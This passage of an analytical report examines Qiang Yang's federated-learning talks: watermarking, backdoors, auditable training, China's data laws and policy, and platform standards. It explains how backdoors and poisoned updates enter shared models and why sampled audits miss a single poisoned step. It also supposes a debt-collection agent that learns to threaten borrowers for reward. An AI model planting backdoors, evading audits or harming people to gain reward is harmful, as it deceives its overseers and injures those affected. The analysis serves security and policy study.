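A federation also needs to know whether someone has stolen its model. Yang's answer in 2022 was FedIPR, which hides a separate watermark for each participant in the shared model. Li, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FedIPR*, another paper with Yang as a co-author, describe these steps:

1. Each participant secretly picks a string of bits, a table of numbers for reading them, and a set of altered inputs with labels of its own choice.
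2. During local training, it adds two penalties to the usual error. One grows when the model doesn't give the altered inputs the chosen labels, and the other when the hidden bits come out wrong.
3. The server averages the models as usual, without learning any of the secrets.
4. If a participant suspects that another company's service uses a stolen copy, it sends in the altered inputs and counts how many get the chosen labels.
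5. If it can get the parameters too, it multiplies some of them by its secret table and reads the bits from the signs of the results.

A match is very unlikely to be luck, since the chance of guessing 40 bits correctly is about one in 1.1 trillion. But a model can hold only a limited number of bits reliably. The version of AlexNet tested has 896 suitable parameters, enough for ten participants with about 90 bits each. When five participants used 400 bits each, their marks interfered and only 75 per cent of the bits matched, though even that was far beyond chance. With 20 participants and 100 bits each, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 90.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 76.5 to 74.3 per cent on the harder CIFAR-100.

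The watermark is good evidence that the claimant, or someone with its secrets, helped train the model. It helps detect free riders who only copy old updates, since the model won't contain their marks. It doesn't show that the claimant contributed useful data, had the right to use that data or trained the model honestly.

The altered inputs are also a backdoor, made in the same way as the stop-sign attack. *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that a malicious participant could plant a harmful rule and pass it off as a watermark, and that two participants with similar triggers but different labels can spoil each other's watermarks. *FedSOV* (2023), which Yang also co-wrote, adds unforgeable digital signatures to support ownership claims. A signature can show who made a claim, but the federation still has to tell an owner's backdoor from an attacker's.

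### Training records that outsiders can check

Auditability barely appears in either deck. The 2020 deck has one line about it, a promise on the FATE slide to make federated learning easier to audit. The 2022 deck doesn't include it among the five parts of trustworthy federated learning. PolyU's summary of Yang's April 2026 keynote in Hong Kong doesn't list it among the challenges he named. Yang was helping to build tools that an auditor could use, but he apparently did not present audit as an aim equal to privacy.

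An auditor needs to know which model the federation started from, who sent which update, which updates the server rejected, and how the rest led to the final model. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning*, designed a public record of this information. The server signs the starting model and publishes the signature on a blockchain, a shared log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. In each round, it compares every participant's gradient with one computed from its own small set of clean data and rejects those that point the wrong way. After training, it publishes masked versions of the gradients.

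The record uses two masks. One works like the random 17 that the two banks shared, and cancels when an auditor adds up the accepted gradients. The other lets the auditor repeat the direction test. If a participant's gradient is (2, −1) and the server's is (3, 1), multiplying matching entries and adding gives 5, and a positive result means the gradient passes. The participant might publish (8, 4) and the server (15, −5), for which the same test gives 100, also positive. The auditor then undoes each round, starting from the masked final model, to check that the result is the starting model the server signed.

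Zeng and colleagues tested this with 20 participants on handwritten digits. When nine of them trained on random labels, accuracy was 97.0 per cent, compared with 91.0 per cent for plain averaging. But participants have to trust the server with their unmasked gradients. Zeng and colleagues also wrongly argue that the published numbers reveal nothing about a gradient. The second mask changes signs at random but multiplies every entry by the same number, so the ratios between entries stay the same apart from their signs. In the earlier linear example, multiplying the gradients of 12, 20 and 4 by 7 gives 84, 140 and 28, and dividing the first two by 28 recovers the customer's record, (3, 5), apart from the signs. Incomes and ages are never negative, so hiding the signs would protect little. Training on many records at once, as in the tests, makes individual records harder to recover, but a bank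 that used small batches could permanently publish its customers' records.

*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) records deposits, payments and fingerprints of the updates on the blockchain, and stores the updates themselves elsewhere. Auditors can see which updates the coordinator left out and whether it paid participants according to the rules. They can check the scores behind those payments only if they have access to the test data or the scoring procedure. Balla and Lalis say the system is not a complete defence against leaks or poisoning.

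Google has gone further in a working product, its Gboard phone keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it. Only secure chips can decrypt the data. These chips hide a program's memory from whoever operates the machine and can prove which program is running. Each upload is tied to a list of permitted programs, and Google publishes those programs in a public log, so outside auditors can check the code that adds the noise for differential privacy. In Google's older system, phone owners could not verify what the server ran.

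Yang's slogan was to move models instead of data. In Google's system the data does move, but Google still calls it federated learning, under a 2024 definition based on users' control over their data rather than where the data stays. Users can check the server, but they have to trust the chips, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current chips have known security limitations.

### When secrecy hides the attacker

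The privacy methods in Yang's first law interfere with his second. If the first bank adds the shared mask of 17 to its false −270, the server receives −253 and can't detect the problem, because the mask makes every number look random. FedCut requires access to each update, and Gu and colleagues left combining it with encryption or noise to future work. Yang's 2022 deck lists privacy protection and model protection side by side without mentioning the conflict.

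Watermarking faces the same difficulty. In *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*, Wenyuan Yang, Shao and colleagues (2022) point out that a server can't put a watermark in a model it can't read. Their solution is for a participant to add it, as in FedIPR. That works for ownership but is unsuitable for detecting poisoning, because participants would be checking themselves.

One remedy is to have a machine inspect the updates without letting its operator see them. *zkFL-Health* (2025) proposes this for hospitals. Secure hardware combines the updates and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a statement without seeing the data behind it. Here the proof shows that the server used exactly the updates the hospitals had committed to and combined them by the agreed rule. If that rule is a plain average, a poisoned update still passes with a valid proof. To catch it, the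 hardware would also have to run a test such as FedCut's, and the proof would have to cover that test.

Proving a model's training is much harder than proving its output, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because training is long, often random and far more complex. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites a proving time of 122 to 249 seconds per step for one method of proving LoRA fine-tuning. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks to prove.

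Checking a sample of training steps takes less work than checking them all. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, in a test with 200 participants, auditing 5 per cent of the training caught over 95 per cent of those who tampered with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Sampling works well against repeated cheating. If auditors check a random 5 per cent of steps, someone who cheats on 60 steps has less than a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection, but someone who cheats on only one has a 95 per cent chance. A single poisoned update can be enough to plant a backdoor.

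### Harms that a clean record leaves open

Even if all these methods worked perfectly together, they would cover only some of the ways AI can do harm. Ten hospitals could fine-tune a language model on their treatment notes without leaking any patient's record, with nobody poisoning the training and a valid proof for every step. A user could then ask the model how to poison someone without a doctor noticing. We can't determine from the training record whether the model would answer, because that depends on what it knows and how it has learned to respond to such requests.

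The agents that Yang turned to in 2026 raise a related problem. Suppose several lenders train an agent to collect debts and reward it for the money it recovers. It may learn that threatening borrowers works. An audit would confirm that the lenders followed the agreed procedure, but the fault is in what they agreed to reward. An explanation of one decision might expose the threats, but the agent may have contacted thousands of people before anyone asks for one.

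Other speakers in China have described a wider set of risks. *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (Sun, 2024) reports that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, said at WAIC in July 2024 that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage. Yang's work directly addresses that concern. But Yao also quoted Alan Turing as saying that the risks are unpredictable once machines have enough computing power, and called for lawyers, economists and governments to help deal with them. At the same conference, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, listed data leaks and the possibility that AI becomes uncontrollable among the risks. He said that only 1 per cent of resources goes to alignment or safety, though Sun gives no source for the figure. Federated learning can help with data leaks, but it does little to prevent loss of control.

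Yang could fairly reply that he was mostly talking about credit models, face scanners and medical predictions. A credit model can't help anyone make a weapon. Its main dangers are that it could leak data, be tampered with or refuse people without a reason. Yang also said in 2020 that AI needs human debugging and supervision. People can't supervise a system whose training they can't check. A backdoor in a powerful model could be far more dangerous than one in a model that reads signs, so the same defences would matter more as models improve.

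Audit could support that reply better than Yang's decks suggest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its training data and finished model, then proves that it trained the model on that data. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the data and model without seeing either. If that calculation were a safety test, a regulator could confirm that the model that passed is the one the developer committed to. But someone would first have to design a test that a dangerous model reliably fails, and neither of Yang's decks proposes one.

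## How do the talks relate to China's privacy-computing industry and data policy?

Chinese law restricts what companies may do with customers' data, while government policy encourages them to trade data and train AI on it. A company that could learn from a partner's data without receiving a copy would seem to satisfy both. Yang's talks addressed the demand for ways to do this, and WeBank was one of several firms trying to meet it.

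### Laws that restrict data and policies that promote it

Three Chinese laws limit how companies handle and share data. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, network operators may not give personal information to others without consent, unless it has been processed so that nobody can identify the person or restore the original. The Data Security Law of 2021 makes companies grade data by importance, with stricter rules for "important data", whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, requires a company that passes a customer's data to another company to tell the customer who will receive it and why, and usually to get separate consent.

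On one slide of his December 2022 deck, Yang dated all three laws to 2021, although the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. He summarized them as advice to get users' consent, prevent leaks and tampering, and write lawful contracts with third parties.

That same month, the CCP Central Committee and State Council published the government's main policy for promoting data use, *Opinions on Constructing a Basic System for Data* (2022), known as the "Data Twenty" after its twenty articles. It treats data as a factor of production, like land or labour, and separates the right to hold data from the rights to use it and to sell products made from it. A hospital could then keep its records and license a company to train a model on them. The policy urges caution about trading raw data. It encourages public bodies to supply models and verification services instead of the raw data they hold, on the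 condition that "data is available but not visible", the slogan in Yang's 2021 deck. The policy also calls for paying data owners according to their contribution, a problem Yang had tried to solve with a formula in 2019.

The overlap doesn't show that Yang influenced the policy. An official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, told Pan Jie of Xinhua (2022) that the commission had led the drafting with an interdisciplinary team of experts, but didn't name the experts. The slogan was also in general use by then. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, had used it ten months earlier to explain federated learning in its *联邦学习场景应用研究报告* (Research Report on Federated Learning Applications, 2022).

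The government set up the National Data Administration in October 2023, according to William Zheng in the South China Morning Post. The agency turned the policy into projects. Its *可信数据空间发展行动计划* (Trusted Data Space Action Plan, 2024) calls for more than 100 trusted data spaces by 2028. In these spaces, organisations share data under common rules about who may use it and for what, and the system records what they do. The plan's glossary defines privacy computing as analysing data without leaking the original, so that the data is 可用不可见 (usable but not visible), and lists federated learning as one of several methods.

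A month later, the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), issued by the NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT, made privacy-computing platforms one of six kinds of facility for sharing data nationally. The guidelines schedule pilots until 2026, large-scale connection in 2027 and 2028, and completion of the main structure by 2029. They also require highly sensitive data to be "traceable and auditable", properties that Yang's slides barely mention.

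By November 2026, the first trusted data space pilots covered 13 cities, 22 industries and 28 companies, and had led to 457 datasets and 136 specialised AI models, China Central Television (CCTV) reported. One pilot combines live information on metro, bus and taxi services at Shanghai's Hongqiao transport hub. Shen Ke, the chief data officer of Shanghai Data Group, said the pilot makes data truly "usable but invisible" because suppliers know who used their data, where and how. Yang used the slogan in his talks to mean that data stayed with its owner and only model information moved. Shen also described bringing the data together, so he was using it to mean control over data that does move.

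The administration launched the second round of pilots that month, tying the programme more closely to AI. The round covers company, industry and city data spaces, and Xinhua reported that it is also meant to find new ways to develop data for AI. According to CCTV, participants will also test charging by the number of tokens a model processes or by the results it achieves. Both methods would be simpler than Yang's formula, but a price per token would not show whose data had made the model useful.

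*'Trusted Data Spaces'*, an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues that besides growth, Beijing wants more control over data. The same usage records that let a hospital check on a drug company could let a regulator check on both.

### Is a gradient personal information?

Companies can argue that they don't need customers' consent to exchange model updates. A retailer that exchanges updates with a bank never sends it a customer's record, and an update based on thousands of customers doesn't describe any one of them. The Personal Information Protection Law doesn't cover anonymised information, which it defines as information that can't identify a specific person and can't be restored.

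This argument is weakest on restoration, since an update can sometimes reveal the record behind it. CAICT's 2022 report, written with ten companies that include Baidu and several specialist vendors, is inconsistent on this point. It states in one passage that the exchanged results involve no information about the raw data, but in others that an attacker can sometimes use them to reconstruct that data. It also concludes that federated learning alone can't protect sensitive data throughout an analysis. If attackers can sometimes reconstruct the raw data, at least some unencrypted updates fail the legal test.

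A server without the key can't restore the data from an encrypted update, but a participant with the key can, and the law's definition of anonymous data doesn't specify who must be unable to restore it. If only the recipient's abilities matter, the update could count as anonymous when the server holds it. If the data must be impossible for anyone to restore, the update is at most "de-identified", the law's term for data that identifies nobody without additional information. De-identified data is still personal data.

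Even if the gradients were perfectly anonymous, Yang's retailer and bank would still share information about identifiable people. When they match their customer lists, the bank learns which of its customers shop at the retailer. CAICT warns that some matching methods leak more than this. If the companies exchange phone numbers scrambled with a public hash function, either can scramble every possible number and look for matches. Chinese mobile numbers have 11 digits and start with 1, so there are at most 10 billion to try, which is easy for a computer. The partial score that the retailer later sends for each applicant is also information about an identifiable person.

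The retailer also has to justify using its customers' purchases to train a credit model. A customer who gives an address for a delivery is not agreeing to help a bank judge borrowers, even if the address never leaves the retailer.

Official policy has not treated privacy computing as a way around consent. In January 2025 the NDRC and five other departments issued a plan for secure data circulation (MLex, 2025, *China unveils implementation plan to strengthen data security, marketization*). The plan requires companies that circulate personal data to either obtain consent or anonymise it. A separate passage encourages "usable but invisible" as a way to use important data. The plan also calls for standards on how to anonymise personal information, which suggests officials knew that companies lacked a clear test.

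Regulators then began to write standards for anonymisation. Beijing's market regulator had a draft local standard by May 2025. From August to October that year, the national cybersecurity standards committee consulted on guidelines and evaluation methods, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025). The national data standards committee also sought organisations to test standards in six areas, including anonymisation and data infrastructure, according to a Shanghai government list of data policies, *数据政策 (Digital Policy)*.

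Until a standard or a court settles the matter, getting consent is safer. A bank can ask a new applicant for permission to consult the retailer, but it is much harder to get permission from the thousands of past customers whose records are needed to train the model. On his slide, Yang told companies to get consent and did not claim that federated learning exempts them.

### FATE, SecretFlow and the WAIC forums

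WeBank's offering was FATE. In his 2022 deck, Yang listed more than 1,000 enterprises and 400 universities for it, but did not say whether they ran it in production or had only tried it. He also listed 427 Chinese patents, as well as 19 organisations in FATE's "eco-system", including Tencent Cloud and the payment network UnionPay.

FATE's best-known rival is SecretFlow (隐语), which Ant Group, the company behind Alipay, released as open source in 2022. SecretFlow combines federated learning with secure multiparty computation and secure hardware. The two overlap, since FATE also includes some multiparty methods. In the 2022 deck, Yang argued that federated learning was "Best for AI Models" and presented multiparty computation as a tool for one-off projects, though a company that made multiparty products would have described the choice differently.

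Specialist vendors compete with both, and some don't accept that the field began with Google or WeBank. CAICT's 2022 report credits Wang Shuang's team with publishing the first federated learning paper, on medical data, in 2013. Wang founded Nvxclouds (锘崴), one of the companies that helped write the report. The report's history of the field mentions Yang only for combining federated learning with another technique for self-driving cars in 2019. Google's phone-keyboard work, which the report dates from 2016, had made the idea well known. DigFin presented WeBank's contribution as extending it from phones to cooperation between businesses.

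Ant co-organised a privacy-computing session at WAIC on 8 July 2021. AntTech's *2021 WAIC Privacy Computing Academic Exchange* (2021) lists speakers from Ant, universities and two smaller vendors. On 5 July 2024 Ant held a forum at WAIC with China Telecom, CAICT and Zhejiang University, where it launched a cloud service for running large models on encrypted data. AntTech's *2024 WAIC Forum on Privacy Computing* lists Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Wei Tao of Ant among the speakers.

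Neither account names Qiang Yang. The Yang who called for unified standards in 2024 was Yang Bo of CAICT. The first account is an announcement and the second a summary, so Qiang Yang could have attended or spoken without being mentioned, but the accounts give no reason to list either forum among his talks.

Open Islands, the open-source community Yang has led, connects the technology to the data trade. Its *2026 中国智能经济发展蓝皮书* (Blue Book on China's Intelligent Economy, 2026) lists the Shenzhen Data Exchange, local data companies and a Changchun city bureau among its contributors. The list shows that the community was still active in May 2026 and had close ties to local government, but not what part Yang had in the book.

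### Standards for platforms that can't work together

Partners willing to join a federation also need compatible platforms. Suppose one bank's platform encrypts the number 60 and another's splits it into 913 and −853, which add up to 60. Both methods protect the number, but neither platform can use what the other sends. The platforms also have to match customers by the same procedure, run the same training algorithm and exchange messages in the same order. A bank whose partners use three incompatible platforms may have to install all three.

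Google and WeBank had different designs, and DigFin wrote in an early interview with Yang that the world needed an equivalent of SWIFT, the network that gives banks a common format for payment messages.

Yang's 2022 slide deck lists two published standards. The China Communications Standards Association issued one in July 2020, which sets out technical requirements and test methods for federated learning products. The other is IEEE 3652.1 of March 2021, which Yang called the first federated learning standard in the world. Twenty participants developed it over six meetings, and it covers ten scenarios. Its full title begins with "Guide", IEEE's term for a document that suggests approaches without requiring any of them. It gives companies a shared vocabulary and architecture, but two products that follow it may still be unable to exchange encrypted updates.

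The deck's list of unfinished standards suggests that Yang knew this. Three of the four documents concern connections between platforms, one of them in finance, and the fourth covers safety assessment in telecoms. The problem remained open well after his talk, and Yang Bo was still asking for unified standards at WAIC in 2024. The 2025 infrastructure guidelines call for common data catalogues, identities and interfaces. These would help a company find data and connect to its owner, but their systems would still need compatible cryptography and algorithms. The national data standards committee worked on 48 national standards and technical documents in 2025, according to Gao Kang of Xinhua (2025).

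CAICT tests privacy-computing products, so a buyer without cryptographers can learn whether a product does what the test requires. Yang's deck calls FATE "Government certified" but doesn't name the certificate or the test. A certificate can't guarantee that a particular bank has set the product up safely, or that the bank's partners won't share the key. CAICT is a useful check on vendors, but it isn't fully independent of them because it also writes reports and organises events with them.

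### What the commercial results show

Yang's 2022 deck gives figures for lending, medicine, news and speech recognition. Most of them lack the comparison a buyer would need.

| Reported result | What it measures | What the slides compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of 0.70 in credit scoring | How well the model ranks bad cases above good ones | Nothing |
| KS of 30 in credit scoring | The widest gap, in percentage points, between the shares of bad and good cases caught by one cut-off | Nothing |
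| 2.4 times the bad rate in the lowest-scoring tenth | How well the score concentrates bad cases | The average applicant |
| Gain of 10 to 20% for small hospitals | Improvement in predicting strokes, presumably in accuracy | An unstated starting level |
| Click-through up 11% | The share of recommended articles that readers open | An unstated starting rate |
| Page views up 21%, reading time up 22% | How much people use the news service | Unstated starting levels |
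| Speech recognition errors down 10 to 20% | How much speech the system transcribes wrongly | An unstated starting rate |

A KS of 30 could mean that a cut-off rejects 55 per cent of bad applicants and 25 per cent of good ones. The 2.4 figure means that if 5 per cent of all applicants turn out badly, 12 per cent of those in the lowest-scoring tenth do. The Chinese text calls the example an anti-fraud score, so "bad" applicants may be fraudsters rather than late payers.

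The percentage gains are ambiguous as well. If readers opened 5 per cent of recommended articles before, an 11 per cent rise could take the rate to 5.55 per cent or, if Yang meant percentage points, to 16 per cent. The first is much more plausible. Even with baselines, the figures wouldn't show how much of each gain came from federation, because the news system also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts recommendations according to how readers respond, and the speech system used transfer learning. To measure federation's contribution, WeBank would have to compare the same method with and without its partners' data, on the same people.

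Evidence from outside WeBank supports a narrower claim. In *数据要素发展报告（2025年）* (Report on the Development of Data as a Factor of Production, 2025), CAICT found that privacy computing and related tools were increasingly mature and basically met the needs of specific scenarios, but judged that a national data market also needed shared infrastructure. It also found that unclear ownership, weak incentives and uncertain legal limits made organisations reluctant to supply data, and that cleaning and labelling data was expensive and slow to bring benefits. Encryption may add much less overhead than it did in FATE's 2020 tests, but it can't reduce the cost of cleaning and labelling data.

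Choosing a partner is expensive too. A promotional article on China.com (2026) for a company that sells federated learning software says that participants still pick datasets from brief descriptions and train test models to see which ones help, wasting computing power and staff time. The company was advertising a remedy, so it had a reason to exaggerate, but a bank that can't look at a dataset does have trouble judging its quality before paying for it.

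Figures for China's data trade don't measure privacy computing. CAICT put the country's data market at over 160 billion yuan in 2024, with only about 30 billion of that on official exchanges. The rest includes ordinary purchases and subscriptions. GDN Online (2026) reported from official figures that the whole data industry reached 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, but that total includes AI software and token services. Neither number shows how much companies spend on federated learning, or how many of the 136 models from the trusted data space pilots used it.

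Yang's position at WeBank gave him a commercial interest in these results. A federated platform becomes more useful as more companies join it, so even free software could bring WeBank partners, influence over standards and better credit models. In the DigFin interview, Yang called sharing data "like a joint investment", and WeBank was looking for partners. Readers therefore have good reason to ask for baseline comparisons and to notice when he favours federated learning over rival methods.

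It isn't evidence that his figures are false. Running real federations also taught him about problems that a purely academic speaker might have missed, such as free riders and unpaid contributors. Because WeBank published FATE's code, researchers could measure how badly encryption slowed it down.
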